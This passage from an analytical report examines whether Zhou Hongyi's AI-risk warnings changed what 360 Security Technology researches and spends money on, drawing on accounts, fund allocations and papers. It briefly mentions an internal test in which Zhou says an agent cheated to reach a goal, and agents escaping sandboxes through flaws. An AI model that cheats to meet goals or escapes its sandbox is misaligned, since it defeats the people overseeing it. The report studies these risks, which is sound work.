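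The capability column is probably the most incomplete, because 360 has released far more models than there are papers in the table. By May 2026 its Hugging Face account held 58 models and 15 datasets. Judging by their names and labels, none of the ten newest models or ten newest datasets was for safety. The three series of Zhinao models, two from 2024 and one from 2025, were general-purpose. TinyR1-S-8B, however, was clearly a safety release.

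### What is missing

None of these works tests Zhou's central claim, that an agent with a strong enough goal will break the rules it has learned. 360 doesn't appear to have published the internal test in which Zhou says an agent cheated. It also doesn't seem to have published research on self-improving AI, on whether AI guards can control other agents, or on the long-term threat to human survival that Zhou described in 2023.

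Some of Zhou's more ordinary concerns are also missing from this research. FABLE addresses hallucination only indirectly, by improving retrieval, and none of the works deals with fraud using faked faces and voices.

360's security work is still relevant to loss of control, because an agent might escape by exploiting a vulnerability like the one 360 found in Dify's sandbox. But we can't learn from this research how often an agent would try to escape, or what kind of training would make it less likely to try.

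360 may have studied these questions without publishing the results. Some of them, such as self-improvement, may require more computing power than it has, but a lack of computing power doesn't explain the absence of published work on goal-driven cheating. The papers on switchable safety and TriPlay-RL show that 360's researchers can take another company's open model, change its training and measure how its behaviour changes. They could use much the same method to study whether a model cheats to reach a goal.

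## Did the warnings change what 360 works on?

Zhou's warnings probably didn't change much of what 360 works on. The company moved money from AI to security before he began warning about language models, and it stopped competing to build the best general-purpose models, apparently for commercial reasons. Its content-safety research is newer, but Chinese regulation explains it at least as well as Zhou's speeches do. On loss of control, 360 has changed its products and slogans but has apparently published no research.

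### Three readings

The warnings and the work could be related in three ways.

The *redirection* explanation is that Zhou became worried and moved people and money towards the dangers he described. If so, 360 would have started new kinds of work, including some that no customer was asking for, and would sometimes have given up income to be careful.

The *repositioning* explanation is that 360 kept doing much the same work and started calling it AI safety. If that is right, we would expect 360 to have changed its slogans and product names faster than its budgets and research, and to have avoided promises that might reduce its sales.

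The remaining possibility is that the warnings and the research have a common cause. People who have spent twenty years chasing hackers tend to see AI as one more system that somebody can break into, and this shapes both what they warn about and what they study. If so, the research should have begun before the warnings, and both should rarely address problems that involve no attacker.

These readings can overlap, since a security company can do useful work and also give it a fashionable name.

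The order of events doesn't show whether Zhou's warnings changed 360's work. 360's first paper on content safety appeared in 2025, two years after his first warnings, which is consistent with the warnings having redirected its research. But ChatGPT came before both, and it gave Zhou something to warn about and 360 a new kind of product to sell and a new subject to study. Research also takes time, so a team may have started before the speech that seems to have inspired it. Zhou also warns so often that almost anything 360 publishes will follow a warning. And since he runs the company, he may choose a product first and then make speeches about why people need it.

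More useful questions are what 360 did before the warnings, what it has given up out of caution, and what a similar company did without Zhou. Qi An Xin, which is roughly comparable, also built a security model and a guard for other models, so a Chinese security company would probably have made similar products whoever ran it.

### What the accounts show

360 spent 3.20 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, according to Quartr's *360 Security Technology (601360) H2 2024 earnings summary* (2025), and 3.23 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *360 Security Technology (601360) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). The table compares this spending with the company's income, in billions of yuan. The 2024 revenue breakdown comes from Moomoo's *360 Security Technology Inc*, a page of stock-market data.

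| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.95 | 8.69 | +9% |
| Internet advertising and services | 4.17 | 4.39 | +5% |
| Paid internet services | 1.38 | 1.95 | +41% |
| Security and "other" | 1.29 | 1.45 | +12% |
| Smart devices | 1.01 | 0.80 | −21% |
| Research and development | 3.20 | 3.23 | +1% |
| Net profit or loss | −1.09 | 0.26 | |

Research spending hardly changed, but it fell from 40 to 37 percent of revenue because revenue grew. In the first quarter of 2026, spending was 801 million yuan, about 9 percent less than a year earlier. These figures make it unlikely that 360 added a large safety programme on top of its existing work, though it could have shifted a large part of its research budget from other subjects to safety.

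The revenue figures also count against the view that the warnings are simply a successful sales campaign. Security and "other" income grew by about 0.16 billion yuan in 2025, while paid internet services grew by 0.57 billion. Advertising still brought in three times as much as security. These figures are an incomplete test, because Zhou gave his strongest warnings and launched Tulongfeng in 2026, and 三六零 doesn't divide revenue by business in its summary for the first half of that year.

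Staff numbers help even less. Morningstar's *360 Security Technology Inc* lists 5,990 employees but doesn't show how many are researchers, or how many of those work on safety.

The 30 billion yuan over ten years that 360 claims, and that 古 links to the security model, averages 3 billion a year. According to the company's accounts, that is close to what it now spends on all research and development, so the figure doesn't measure how much 360 has spent on securing AI.

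### A choice made before ChatGPT

The clearest evidence of 360's priorities is how it has spent the 4.84 billion yuan, after costs, that it raised by selling new shares in December 2020. The company has to report how it uses this money, so its reports show spending by project.

360 had planned nine projects costing 9.51 billion yuan but raised only about half of that, so it had to make cuts. In April 2022 the board dropped six of the projects, including one for search and one for children's products, and reorganised the other three. 360 reports that the allocation for a cybersecurity research centre still rose from 515 million yuan to 2.34 billion, while that for an AI research centre fell from 1.16 billion to 178 million.

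ChatGPT came out seven months later, and Zhou's warnings about GPT models followed in March 2023, so they can't have caused a decision made in 2022. 360 also didn't give the AI centre a larger share once language models took off. It declared the AI centre project complete in April 2025, after spending 173 million yuan on it. By June 2026 it had spent 1.74 billion yuan on the cybersecurity centre, including 385 million in the first half of that year, and that project is due to continue until June 2027.

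This is good evidence that security came first, but it has limits. The cybersecurity centre's allocation is less than 360 spends on research and development in a year. 360 probably paid for most of Zhinao from its ordinary budget, so a small AI centre doesn't mean the company put little effort into AI. The third surviving project, a data centre with an allocation of 2.02 billion yuan, could support either security or AI work. The cybersecurity centre may also have spent a good part of its money on AI.

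According to 三六零, the company used 1.13 billion yuan from the same fund in 2024, compared with 1.74 billion in all the earlier years together. It had allocated this money in 2022, before Zhou started warning about AI in 2023, and the total covers the data centre as well as research. The increase therefore doesn't show that 360 was responding to his warnings.

### Leaving the race for foundation models

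360 gradually gave up competing on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rely. Early on, it decided it could make money from AI without having the best model. In the summary of its 2023 annual report, 三六零 (2024) presented AI search and an AI browser as ways to attract users, and described a shift from advertising towards services that users pay for. It claimed that nearly 200 million people a day used its browser and start page on computers. 360 could offer access to these users to model developers, who need an audience for their products.

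360 opened its antivirus program, browser, search engine and devices to models from 15 other developers in August 2024, through its AI assistant. 钛媒体 lists Baidu, Tencent and Huawei's cloud business among the partners, along with young companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax. People could use these rival models without installing anything extra.

The retreat was only partial. In April 2025, 360 told investors that it had further improved Zhinao, which it described as its own 100-billion-parameter general model, and that it had trained and delivered specialised models in nearly 20 fields. Quartr mentions more upgrades to Zhinao in the first half of 2025, several months after Zhou had said that companies like his didn't need to join the race.

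By then other companies were giving strong models away. According to 三六零, 360's management praised DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen at a results briefing on 30 April 2025 and recommended that Chinese developers keep publishing open models so that more people could use them. A company that can build on such models for free has much less reason to train its own. 360's "All in Agent" strategy followed in August.

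Zhou made 360's retreat from foundation models explicit in October 2026. When an interviewer asked how much longer he could keep fighting, he said 360 would not compete on foundation models and had chosen to focus on agent platforms and AI security, 钛媒体 reports. He said the company didn't have to be the most dazzling one, but it had to survive the AI wave.

### Was it the cost or the risk?

Zhou's answer was about surviving competition. He had given a similar reason in November 2024, when he told Ren and Yang that companies making specialised models didn't have to compete on computing power and data.

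360's finances at the time make this believable. In the same month that it opened its products to rival models, 三六零 reported that its revenue for the first half of 2024 had fallen 18 percent and that it had lost 341 million yuan. Its operations had used 470 million yuan of cash, after bringing in 130 million a year earlier.

But 360 wasn't running out of money. For 2024, the year of its largest recent loss, Zhou proposed a dividend of about 700 million yuan, according to 三六零. At the end of March 2026 the company still had 20.4 billion yuan in cash and bank deposits. When 三六零 explained the loss in advance, it blamed falling revenue and gross profit and losses at companies it partly owned, but didn't mention the cost of AI. Research spending of 40 percent of revenue still made it harder to earn a profit.

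360 could have spent more on foundation models, but probably decided that the money would earn too little. Its larger rivals could outspend it, and open models were reducing what customers would pay. Agents looked more promising. In *AI赋能全业务布局，安全龙头迎成长新拐点* (2026), Lian Tianlong of Bohai Securities estimates that the Chinese market for AI agents could reach 13.5 billion yuan in 2026, about 73 percent more than the year before. He suggests that 360's next hit could be an automated production line for comic dramas.

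Fear of AI is a poor explanation for the retreat because 360 moved towards agents, which Zhou considers far more dangerous than models without tools. 360 also built Tulongfeng, which a company afraid of AI would probably have hesitated to do.

360 could reasonably defend selling controls on other people's agents by saying that a security company should work where the danger is. That argument doesn't explain why 360 also wants to sell agents itself.

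### Has caution cost 360 anything?

Zhou risks very little by issuing a warning. An action that 360 would regret if the danger proved imaginary would be better evidence that he means it.

360 has withheld one model, the version of its switchable model that can answer without restraint. It gave up little by doing so, because the model was a research project that 360 wasn't relying on for sales. The company also took its children's watch off the market after the scandal of August 2024. Public anger explains that withdrawal better than general caution about AI does, since by November Zhou was promoting 360's first children's watch with a built-in language model.

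360 does not always wait until it understands a danger before releasing a product. It released the "security lobster" in March 2026 and had turned to more manageable agents by June. Changing course was sensible, but a cautious company would have found the problem before customers installed the product.

The state institute that assessed Tulongfeng in October 2026 examined how well it finds flaws, not how safe it is. A safety evaluation would check, for example, whether a customer could use it to attack somebody else's computers. No independent test of 360's guard model seems to be public.

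360 has teams dedicated to the security of AI software, including the AIVul Team and the AI Security Lab. Whether it has a team for loss of control is unconfirmed. 古 also reports that 360 led the creation of an alliance for large-model security, in which universities, research institutes and companies share results and develop products. The alliance could be useful, but 古 mentions no duty that would require 360 to give up a sale.

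It is also unconfirmed whether 360 has set a danger threshold, a level of risk at which a developer promises in advance to stop or add protection. For example, 360 could promise, without waiting for a law, not to sell an agent that escapes from its sandbox more than once in 10,000 trials. Nor is it confirmed whether 360 has signed the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by Chinese AI companies from December 2024. A signature would matter, but less than a threshold that outsiders could check.

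The cost of a small research team can't be the obstacle. If each researcher cost one million yuan a year, including computers, a team of 20 would cost 20 million yuan a year. That is about 0.6 percent of 360's research and development spending in 2025, and about 3 percent of the dividend Zhou proposed for 2024.

### Cybersecurity

360's security business best explains both its cybersecurity work and Zhou's warnings. Its researchers were finding flaws in AI software in 2017, and the board made security its priority in April 2022. When Zhou told 钛媒体 why he feared hacking agents, he cited the roughly 60 foreign state-backed hacking groups that 360 claims to have caught. He also said people should overestimate the enemy when they analyse the danger, as one would expect from a security company.

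Tulongfeng is the strongest evidence that the warnings changed what 360 works on, because it is a new product and Zhou justifies it with his warnings. But the spread of AI that can find software flaws would have given any security company a reason to build such a tool. Zhou's fears may have helped the project get money or staff sooner, but there is no public evidence of that.

### Content safety

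It is more plausible that the warnings changed 360's work on content safety. Training a model to give safer answers is very different from hunting for viruses, so 360's papers of 2025 and 2026 show a change in what it studies. They also report experiments, so they are more than old work under a new name.

Still, the papers fit the market's needs at least as well as they fit Zhou's speeches. Chinese companies must keep banned content out of their chatbots, and the researchers trained their model partly on the categories in the government's safety requirements. 360 was already selling content filters and a small supervising model in October 2023, before the papers came out.

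Zhou has warned about hallucination since 2023, more steadily than about almost anything else. Yet 360 has released only one paper that bears on the problem, and only indirectly, and it has published no error rate for its products. If his warnings had directed the research, the company should have published much more on hallucination by now. Its research has gone further on harmful content, where the legal pressure is clearer.

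### Loss of control

The public evidence on loss of control fits repositioning better than a change in what 360 works on. The protections 360 recommends against runaway agents are mostly conventional security controls. Its language changed along with its business. Deep News reports that 360 announced a new mission, vision and values on the same day as "All in Agent". The current mission, which mentions AI, probably dates from then.

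Since July 2026, Zhou has stressed agents that do damage without an attacker. His warnings have moved beyond 360's traditional expertise, while the company's published research has stayed within it. A common cause alone would not have predicted this, because it would lead us to expect warnings about attackers.

360 may still do such research. The internal cheating test Zhou described suggests somebody at the company is looking at the problem. And if his account of why Nami Work doesn't use OpenClaw's design is accurate, evidence of danger did change a product.

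Some of what Zhou now says about loss of control may come from 360's own failure to make an agent safe. By June 2026, 360 had given up trying to make OpenClaw safe, before Zhou gave his strongest warnings about goal-driven agents in July and October. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly influenced him too, and he had warned about agents' mistakes as early as 2025.
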